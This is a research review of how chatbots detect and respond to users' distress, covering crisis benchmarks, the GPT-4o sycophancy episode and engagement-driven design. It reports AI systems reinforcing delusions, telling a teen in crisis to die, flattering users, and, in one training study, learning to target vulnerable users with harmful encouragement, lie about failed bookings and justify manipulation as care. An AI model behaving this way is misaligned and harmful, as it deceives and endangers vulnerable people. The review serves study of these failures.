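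The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often. The older models are no longer in their makers' apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, and their figures do not show exactly what most people experienced at the time.

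*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a smaller audit of earlier models, found a similar trend. It tested nine chatbots with a system called SIM-VAIL. Newer models showed less concerning behaviour than older ones, except in the Grok family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 scored highest.

Companion chatbots seem to respond worse than general-purpose ones to teenagers in crisis. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a JAMA Network Open study in which researchers tested both kinds on simulated teenagers in crisis. The general-purpose chatbots failed to refer the user to suitable help in about 25% of conversations. The companions did worse on all five measures, which included empathy and recognising when a human professional should take over. In the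 scenario about suicidal thoughts, one chatbot told the user to go ahead and die.

### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measures recognition and action separately. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. For each conversation, a language model drafted a checklist and a clinician revised it heavily. A checklist might require the reply to recognise a possible suicide attempt, name the American 988 crisis line and suggest a step to calm the person. The checklists contain 6,901 criteria in total, weighted by importance, and three language models decide by majority vote whether a reply meets each one.

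The team tested 25 models and ran each three times. The median model satisfied 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best, Muse Spark 1.2, 88.4%. By type of criterion, the results were:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
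| Give suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| State that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The low score for the last item is weak evidence about care, because the template for drafting checklists included that item by default. The rest of the table shows that models are better at avoiding mistakes than at giving practical help.

Across all 25 models and three runs, 53,475 scored conversations had criteria both for recognising a crisis and for taking actions involving resources. Models met every recognition criterion in 36,337 of these (68%), but in 12,824 of those (35.3%) they missed at least one resource criterion. They met every criterion of both kinds in 44% of the 53,475 conversations. The best model missed at least one resource criterion in 15.9% of the crises it recognised, and the weakest did so in 69.6%.

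A conversation can miss a resource action and still offer some help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations in this gap and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help at some point, though only 82% did so in the final reply. The remaining failures were mostly generic or incomplete guidance, such as advice to talk to someone when the clinician wanted a specific service. If the sample is typical, about 2% of fully recognised crises ended without any route to human help.

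The TIME report *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) likewise describes new research in which chatbots spotted distress well but frequently failed to refer users. For DistressBench, at least, "failed to refer" would be too strong a term for most of the gap.

A benchmark by Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay to improve their models' behaviour, found a similar weakness. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns for its suicide tests, and that trained psychologists held the conversations with the chatbots. GeekWire reports that the leading models often recognised distress and generally avoided harmful replies, but consistently fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis. Because people played the users, the gap between recognising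 distress and responding adequately is unlikely to be just a side effect of using simulated users.

Mpathic also found that models handled explicit risk better than subtle risk and had particular difficulty in conversations about eating disorders. In DistressBench, however, models scored about the same when the user expressed vague despair (71.6%) as when the user named a method or target (70.7%). Both results can be right because each DistressBench checklist sets its own standard. A vague message may call for less action than an explicit one, so similar scores do not mean that models notice both equally well.

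Models also did not do noticeably better as the situation became more urgent. Their average score was 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on a plan.

### Why a better detector might not help

Rein and colleagues investigated why models omit actions that clinicians want. They paired each reply that failed a criterion with one that met it. They then asked the model that wrote the failing reply which of the two was better, without showing it the criterion. In a second condition, they showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it. The experiment covered 22 models and 3,922 failed criteria.

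For 85.0% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not consider it the better message. For only 4.1%, it could not tell the two replies apart. Many failures therefore seem to reflect a different idea of a good reply. In 39.4% of their explanations about resources, the models explicitly defended leaving the action out.

The models were judging finished replies, and a model may omit something while writing for other reasons. The disagreement was also partly about style. When the researchers replaced the clinician's reply with another model's reply that met the same criterion, models preferred the replacement 34.0% of the time, up from 10.4% for the clinician's reply. Even so, telling these models more accurately how the user feels would not by itself change which reply they prefer.

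Detection can make the response worse. One of the tested services returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that only checks whether a chatbot avoids harmful content would count all of these empty responses as successes.

Harmful content can also appear alongside good advice. Axios' *Study*, an account of Transluce's findings, reports that a model may urge the user to seek support and still supply what they asked for, such as a farewell note, fiction about suicide or a story that encourages a delusion. Older systems were more likely to provide the harmful material with no supportive message, so mixed replies are an improvement. But a grader who checks only for a helpline number would pass a reply that also includes a farewell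 note.

The helpline in such a reply does not prove that the model detected the danger, since the word "suicide" may be enough to trigger one. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models often miss the distress behind a practical request, and "they'll still help with the task". During the research, a friend showed Schwettmann suicide fiction Claude had been writing for them, including a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. Refusing all such writing would block ordinary novelists, so better detection could help in these cases if it changed the reply.

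### Withdrawing from the user

A chatbot may also respond to risk by becoming less willing to talk. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) studied this in OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. Forty-three therapists and trainees played five fictional clients with seven known risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, including hopelessness, a previous attempt and a diagnosis of depression. Each client disclosed one factor per message, in a different random order, and the participants worded every disclosure themselves.

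After each reply, the participant recorded whether the model named the danger, expressed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited further discussion. Across 829 annotated replies, OLMo became less likely to invite further discussion as the disclosures accumulated, and it often failed to acknowledge the risk explicitly. Judd and colleagues warn that users may experience this as dismissal or abandonment. They cite clinical evidence that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

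The experiment cannot establish that OLMo was reacting to risk. Every message added one risk factor, so risk and conversation length rose together. OLMo might have invited less discussion by the seventh message of any conversation. Equally long conversations without risk factors would show whether distress in particular made OLMo invite less discussion. The finding also comes from one model, and current commercial chatbots may behave differently.

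### Supportive replies that sustain the problem

Weilnhammer and colleagues designed SIM-VAIL to find a less obvious kind of harm. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. A language model played each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored every turn on 13 dimensions of mental health risk.

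Harmful reinforcement is a loop in which a reply that would suit most people strengthens a particular person's condition. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a door handle could have contaminated them, and the chatbot says they are safe. The relief makes them more likely to ask again. If someone is in a manic episode, a chatbot's enthusiasm about their plans can encourage them to do more and sleep less.

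In both cases the chatbot could correctly identify the emotion, as anxiety or excitement, and still make matters worse by responding in the usual way. An emotion label alone would not prevent this, because the appropriate reply depends on the condition behind the feeling. Most anxious people can safely be told that a door handle is harmless, but a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder may need help tolerating the doubt.

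Concerning behaviour was highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It tended to increase during the conversation, most steeply in mania and psychosis. Reducing one kind of risk could also increase another, which is a problem for a developer who optimises a single safety score.

The increase over time may partly reflect the method. SIM-VAIL uses Petri, an auditing program in which a model plays the user and probes for failures. If the probing intensifies with each message, the chatbot's replies may worsen faster than they would with an ordinary user. The conversation also stops once the auditor flags a violation, which removes some of the worst cases from the later turns and could make a real increase look smaller.

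DistressBench was released with 20 much longer conversations. In each, a trained tester exchanged about 40 messages with the same Gemini model and deliberately tried to make it fail. The testers recorded at least one violation in 18 of the conversations. Sycophantic engagement occurred in 15, emotional dependency in 10 and reinforcement of psychosis in 10. These results show that persistent pressure can produce such failures, but not how often they occur in ordinary long conversations.

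### Simulated users and model judges

Nearly all of this evidence depends on simulated users or scripts. These let researchers test every chatbot on the same crisis without endangering anyone, and repeat the test when a new model appears. But a simulated person may not write, resist or change their mind as a real one would. In DistressBench, the user's later messages are fixed in advance, so the user cannot calm down after a good reply or become more upset after a bad one.

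Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) built VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation, at the mental health company Spring Health. It uses one language model that can react as the conversation develops and a second that judges the result. The scoring guide covers five separate skills: detecting risk, asking about it directly, guiding the user to human care, being supportive and respecting the limits of AI. The most serious mistake on each skill determines its rating, so a kind tone cannot make up for failing to mention a crisis line.

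Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested an early version with six clinicians. Three of them rated each of 90 conversations, which used ten user profiles and three chatbots. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77, and the model judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were and how well they conveyed the intended level of risk. The study therefore supports the model judge more strongly than the simulated users.

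All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained with the same guide and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations, which should make their ratings more alike. In DistressBench, the panel of three models agreed with individual clinicians at 0.73, compared with 0.64 among the clinicians themselves. Rein and colleagues caution that the higher figure does not mean the panel is more expert, since its majority vote smooths out individual errors.

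One of the three judges, Llama 4 Maverick, was also the lowest-scoring chatbot in the benchmark and met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising distress. A model can judge well and still miss distress as a chatbot, because a judge is given the criterion and only has to check a finished reply. Skill as a judge is therefore poor evidence that a model will notice distress in conversation.

The clinicians agreed least often about recognition, giving the same verdict 75.1% of the time. The guidelines did not specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could show awareness by acting on it. If the man in the earlier example hints at suicide and the chatbot immediately gives him a crisis line, clinicians might disagree about whether to give credit for recognition. DistressBench therefore measures recognition that is visible in the reply, which may differ from what the model inferred.

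Judging individual turns is harder still. Rein and colleagues asked three clinicians whether each of 492 chatbot turns was safe. The clinicians' agreement was close to chance (kappa of about 0.03), and the researchers withdrew the measure. SIM-VAIL's finding that risk grows over a conversation relies on different turn-by-turn ratings, produced by a model. Its risk scores from two model judges correlated at 0.9, but both judges could make the same mistakes. One of the study's psychiatrists also checked the judge on conversations chosen to be clearly risky or clearly safe. It performed almost perfectly on these, but borderline turns would be a harder test. The version published in Nature Medicine, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), includes a validation study with a group of clinicians.

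Evaluations can also reward different behaviour. VERA-MH expects at least one direct question about safety when there are signs of suicide risk, whereas Anthropic tells Claude to avoid such questions and offer resources, so Claude could lose marks for following its instructions. VERA-MH also marks a chatbot down for presenting resources in an overwhelming way, while DistressBench gives longer replies more chances to meet its criteria, even though a frightened person may not read a long reply. DistressBench's top model wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all models, and fell from first to seventh after a simple adjustment for length.

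Researchers can make simulations more realistic by basing them on real use. OpenAI and Anthropic analysed how people discuss mental health with their chatbots and shared anonymised patterns with Transluce, but not the conversations themselves. Other teams replay real logs of delusional conversations, which keeps what people wrote but can't show how they would have answered a better reply. Evaluations are also limited by their choice of topic. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most concentrate on emergencies, which leaves everyday stress and relationship problems less well tested. Hopelessness and dependence can develop in those conversations too.

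### What happens to real users

No published study appears to have measured whether people do better because a chatbot detected their emotional state. *EmoAgent* comes closest in design, since it compares symptoms before and after a conversation. But a language model generated those symptoms by predicting how the person it was simulating might answer a depression questionnaire, so the comparison does not measure changes in a real person's mood. Rein and colleagues state explicitly that they do not claim their scores predict real-world harm.

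Evidence from live conversations is also limited to the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's estimate of 65% to 80% fewer poor replies is based on what ChatGPT wrote. The audit of Ash, the mental health chatbot described earlier, found that Ash had offered crisis resources in most of the sessions its classifier missed, but the audit did not check whether users rang anyone or felt safer the next day.

Such a study would need many participants if it measured suicide attempts. Suppose that 2% of users whom a classifier flags would attempt suicide within a year, and that a better response would reduce this to 1.8% (both figures are invented). A trial with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level would need about 73,000 people in each group. OpenAI estimates that over a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so finding enough people would be easier than learning what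 happened to them. Researchers would need access to medical records or would have to rely on surveys, which people in crisis may not answer.

Withholding help from half of the participants would also be hard to justify. A company could instead compare two responses that clinicians consider equally reasonable, such as a banner with and without a direct question about safety. It could also compare users whose scores fall just above the classifier's threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike except that only one sees the banner, so a difference in how they feel a month later would be evidence of its effect. This would show the effect only for borderline cases, but those are the cases in which a company has to decide whether to act.

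## How training on user approval turns recognition into agreement

A chatbot that recognises a user's mood can use that information to help the user or merely to please them, depending largely on how it was trained. Suppose the man in the earlier example, still furious, asks whether to send an email calling his manager a bully. The chatbot could agree that the manager deserves it, or it could sympathise and then point out that the man could lose his job over the email. If he rates both replies that evening, he is more likely to give the first a thumbs-up.

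### From ratings to behaviour

Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The ratings come from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or from paid raters who choose between two answers. A rating doesn't show whether the person liked an answer because it was right or because it was flattering.

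If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose raters choose the more agreeable of two equally good replies 55% of the time. The formula fits this preference if the more agreeable reply scores 0.2 points higher.

Training the chatbot for high scores usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and d is the score advantage of agreeing, the best balance between reward and penalty is

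new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(d/β)

If the original model agreed 30% of the time, the trained model agrees 76% of the time when β is 0.1 and 96% when β is 0.05. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which raters chose sycophantic replies over correct ones at significant rates. It argues that collecting more comparisons can't solve the problem, because a choice between two replies never records the rater's reason. The argument is convincing for more data of the same kind, but a developer could also change the raters' task, for example by having them check the facts first. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most evidence of sycophancy increasing after RLHF is observational and often leaves open whether the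 learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination is responsible.

### Learning whom to please

The reward depends on the user's message as well as the reply. Agreement that delights one user may annoy another, so a model earns more approval if it can tell them apart. Let p be the probability that a user wants agreement, a the approval gained by agreeing with someone who wants it, and c the approval lost by agreeing with someone who doesn't. Agreeing pays when

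p > c / (a + c)

This is the same rule that set the threshold for a crisis banner, with approval in place of benefit and harm. Suppose a and c are equal, so the threshold is 50%, and only 2% of users want the chatbot to endorse a harmful plan. Endorsing everyone's plans would lose approval. But if the model can pick out 90% of those users while misjudging 1% of the others, about 65% of the users it picks out will want agreement, and endorsing their plans will gain approval. Better recognition therefore lets a model gain approval by agreeing in cases where a less perceptive model would get more approval by staying honest.

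Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training can produce this kind of targeting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

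In the first version, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who felt drawn to violence, theft or drugs, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. In a more realistic version of the therapy-like conversations, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to treat the rest appropriately. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

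OpenAI's classifiers screen for overdependence on a chatbot, among other states, to protect people. The model in this experiment learned to recognise overdependence without labels, because that state predicted which users would reward harmful advice.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

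Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before, probably because few test questions resembled those users' messages. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer reading the reasoning could mistake manipulation for concern.

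The main weakness of the study, which was published at a machine learning conference in 2025, is that the researchers decided what their simulated users would reward. Real vulnerable people may rate less consistently, which would make them harder to target. The models were also small by today's standards, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour. The experiment shows that models trained on approval can learn to identify and exploit a small minority of users, but not how often this happens in real products.

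### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. That November, a New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

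OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

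A small change in weighting can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point below an honest one on the primary signal and two points above it on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs score is given a weight of 0.4 and added to the primary score, the honest reply comes out 0.2 points ahead. If the weight rises to 0.6, the flattering reply comes out 0.2 points ahead. OpenAI has not disclosed the weights it used.

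Most of the tests before launch went well, including OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The company then gave several candidate versions to small groups of users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked with HH and thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in extravagant language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI said testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some said the model felt slightly off. The accounts differ on how clear the staff's warning was, but in both, OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it.

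The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In such replies, the model goes along with the user's mood when it should help the user step back from it.

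On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But that version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

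It is unclear why users in the trial liked a model that others disliked so quickly. One flattering reply can be pleasant, but praise for every idea soon loses its value, so early ratings may not have reflected what people noticed over a weekend. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

The case fits the mechanism but doesn't isolate its effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and neither of its accounts describes a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The Times reported that teams inside the company similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over problems such as sycophancy even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process,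 three years after Anthropic started testing for it.

### Why people reward agreement

Experiments with people support the first step of the mechanism. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 chatbots endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that on average they did so 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

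Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom forum readers had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference between people who received sycophantic replies and those who received critical ones.

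| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The smaller effects in the live chat are probably the better guide to ordinary use, because people could weigh the chatbot's opinion against their own memories of the conflict. When they wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

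People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chat and the experiment on wording, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A developer training on these ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

A friendly tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt, their willingness to repair the conflict, their ratings of quality or their intention to return. Participants rated agreement higher whether or not the tone was friendly. This suggests that a chatbot can disagree kindly without weakening its advice, but that being kind won't recover the approval it loses by disagreeing.

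The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from agreement making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say neutral replies were hard to create because participants often read them as agreement. The experiments also measured only immediate intentions, not whether participants later repaired their relationships or returned to the chatbot.

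### How much sycophancy begins with approval

Before any training on ratings, a language model learns from a large body of text and then from sample answers, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open model families with three to eight billion parameters. Their three benchmarks tested whether the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image.

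Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences.

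This is strong evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, but it applies less to the GPT-4o update, because the open models learned from fixed sets of comparisons rather than ratings by users of a live product. Sycophancy also had limited room to increase on some tests, since one model already echoed users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training. Approval may also influence training through the sample answers. OpenAI says existing models write some of the answers it uses for supervised fine-tuning, and those models may have learned from ratings themselves.

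### Warmth and errors

Friendliness can also lead to agreement when no one is rating replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the results, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

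The warm models made more errors, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so the average increase on plain questions is below the headline figure. The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, their attitude to the chatbot or a false belief:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
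|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap between the two models, so the models were not simply reacting to any emotional language. Text written by people may contain many examples of someone softening the truth for a sad friend, and warmth training may strengthen that pattern.

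To check whether any fine-tuning would cause the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Using a system prompt to tell the original models to be warm also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the cause. They fine-tuned three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. Training on the original replies hurt performance as much as training on the warm ones, or more. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the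 loss to a mismatch between the long, casual training conversations and the short factual tests.

GPT-4o wrote the cold replies used in one control, whereas the unaltered replies in the other came from the original ChatGPT logs and may have been worse training material. That could explain why only one control reduced accuracy. Shi and colleagues show that developers shouldn't blame warmth for every error after fine-tuning. But a general mismatch in the training data does not obviously explain why sadness widened the gap when anger and happiness did not.

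### Being warm while disagreeing

OpenAI has said that it can train warmth and sycophancy independently. Shi and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They wrote 4,803 training examples in a tone suited to each task, with direct replies for maths and law, firm ones where a user pushed for agreement, professional ones for medicine and safety, and warm ones for emotional support. After this training, the Llama model resisted the user's opinion on 9.6% of test questions, up from 3.7%. Its safety score rose by eight points, but its coding score fell by 11.

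The model still gave in more than 90% of the time, so this is a modest success. Matching tone to topic is also hard when one message covers several topics. The man's question about the email needs both sympathy and a warning, and a system that classifies it as emotional support may leave out the warning.

Anthropic found a similar tension in its own models. It had newer models continue, from partway through, a broad set of older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. The company sees this as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

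This explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of their willingness to push back. Anthropic also did not select the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. In separate tests where another model played the user from the start, all three were 70% to 85% less sycophantic than an earlier Claude model. A model can therefore do well in a new conversation and still go along with a bad one already under way. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did far better when they took over troubled conversations about suicide and self-harm, which suggests that models can change direction when their training prepares them to.

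Users' reactions make the trade-off harder to avoid. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions, and some people complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. By late November, users could choose a "friendly" personality for ChatGPT. A friendly personality need not be sycophantic, but users who miss the old model may miss its agreement as much as its tone.

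Validation sometimes helps. A woman who blames herself for her partner's violence needs to hear that it isn't her fault, and a thumbs-up for that reply rewards an answer that is kind and true. Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts can't show the effect of such replies, because forum readers had judged the advice seeker to be in the wrong in all of them. Anthropic thinks its newer models handle conversations about suicide better partly because they acknowledge what users believe without reinforcing it. Shi and colleagues found that training on warm replies raised all three models' scores on a test of counselling replies, in one case from 3.47 to 4.28. But a language model graded those replies, and none of these studies measured how distressed people were doing weeks after receiving validation.

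After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Later ratings should catch some harms that a thumbs-up misses. If the man sends the email and loses his job, he may think less of the chatbot that encouraged him. But he may instead blame his manager and stay grateful to the chatbot for taking his side. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and people who see it that way have little reason to lower their rating later.

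## How designing for time spent uses emotional cues

A developer can train a chatbot without user ratings by using engagement figures from its usage logs as the reward. Emotion affects these figures because people tend to stay with someone who takes their side and find it awkward to leave someone who seems hurt.

### A small model of the trade-off

Suppose a chatbot can answer the man in the earlier example in two ways. It can agree that his manager is a bully and say it is always there for him, or it can sympathise briefly and suggest he ring one of the friends he has been avoiding. The scores below are invented.

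| Reply | Engagement | His wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Validating | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Pointing outward | 0.5 | +0.3 |

If the company gives engagement a weight of w and wellbeing a weight of 1 − w, the total scores are

validating = 0.8w − 0.2(1 − w) = w − 0.2

pointing outward = 0.5w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.2w + 0.3

The validating reply scores higher when w exceeds 0.625, so a company could give wellbeing more than a third of the weight and still choose the reply that harms him.

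Now suppose that the validating reply scores 0.8 on engagement with every user and harms only those in distress. Without a detector, the company can protect distressed users only by directing everyone to outside support, which cuts average engagement from 0.80 to 0.50. With a detector that flags 5% of turns as distressed, it can change the reply on those turns alone. Average engagement is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785, a loss of less than 2%. Even so, a company that gives engagement a weight above 0.625 would still prefer the validating reply on the flagged turns.

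The loss in engagement is small partly because the example counts turns, but distressed people may be among the heaviest users. If 5% of users are distressed but write 30% of all turns, average engagement falls by 11%, to 0.71, which a product manager would notice.

A company can also use the same detector to increase retention by choosing a different reply for distressed users. For example, a third, clingy reply might score 1.0 on engagement with distressed users but only 0.6 with everyone else, who find it tiresome. Using it for everyone would lower average engagement from 0.80 to 0.62, so no company would want to do that. Using it only on the 5% of turns that the detector flags would raise the average to 0.81.

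### When the company sees only engagement

The model assumes the company knows the wellbeing scores, but its logs do not contain them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a platform can go wrong even when its only goal is its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

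Their model gives each user two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the item in front of it, while a thoughtful self decides whether to open the app at all and would like to stop at some point. After each item, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. The item pulls the impulsive self on to the next one with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness. Each item is worth v on average while the thoughtful self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. Then

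expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants and the second covers the overrun. If the net benefit would be negative, the thoughtful self stays away. The table uses invented values, with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Version of the product | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
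|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Very moreish | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |

Two of these versions produce sessions of six items, even though one leaves the user better off than the original did and the other leaves the user worse off. If a platform keeps increasing moreishness, engagement climbs steadily until the user abruptly leaves for good, which the paper calls going "cold turkey".

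Kleinberg and colleagues designed their model with feeds of posts and videos in mind. A chatbot user has to type something to continue, which gives the user more chances to reflect and stop. But a chatbot writes each reply for one person, so it can tailor its appeal to that person's mood. Their model also leaves out how past use changes what someone wants later, which is central to emotional reliance.

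### XiaoIce and turns per session

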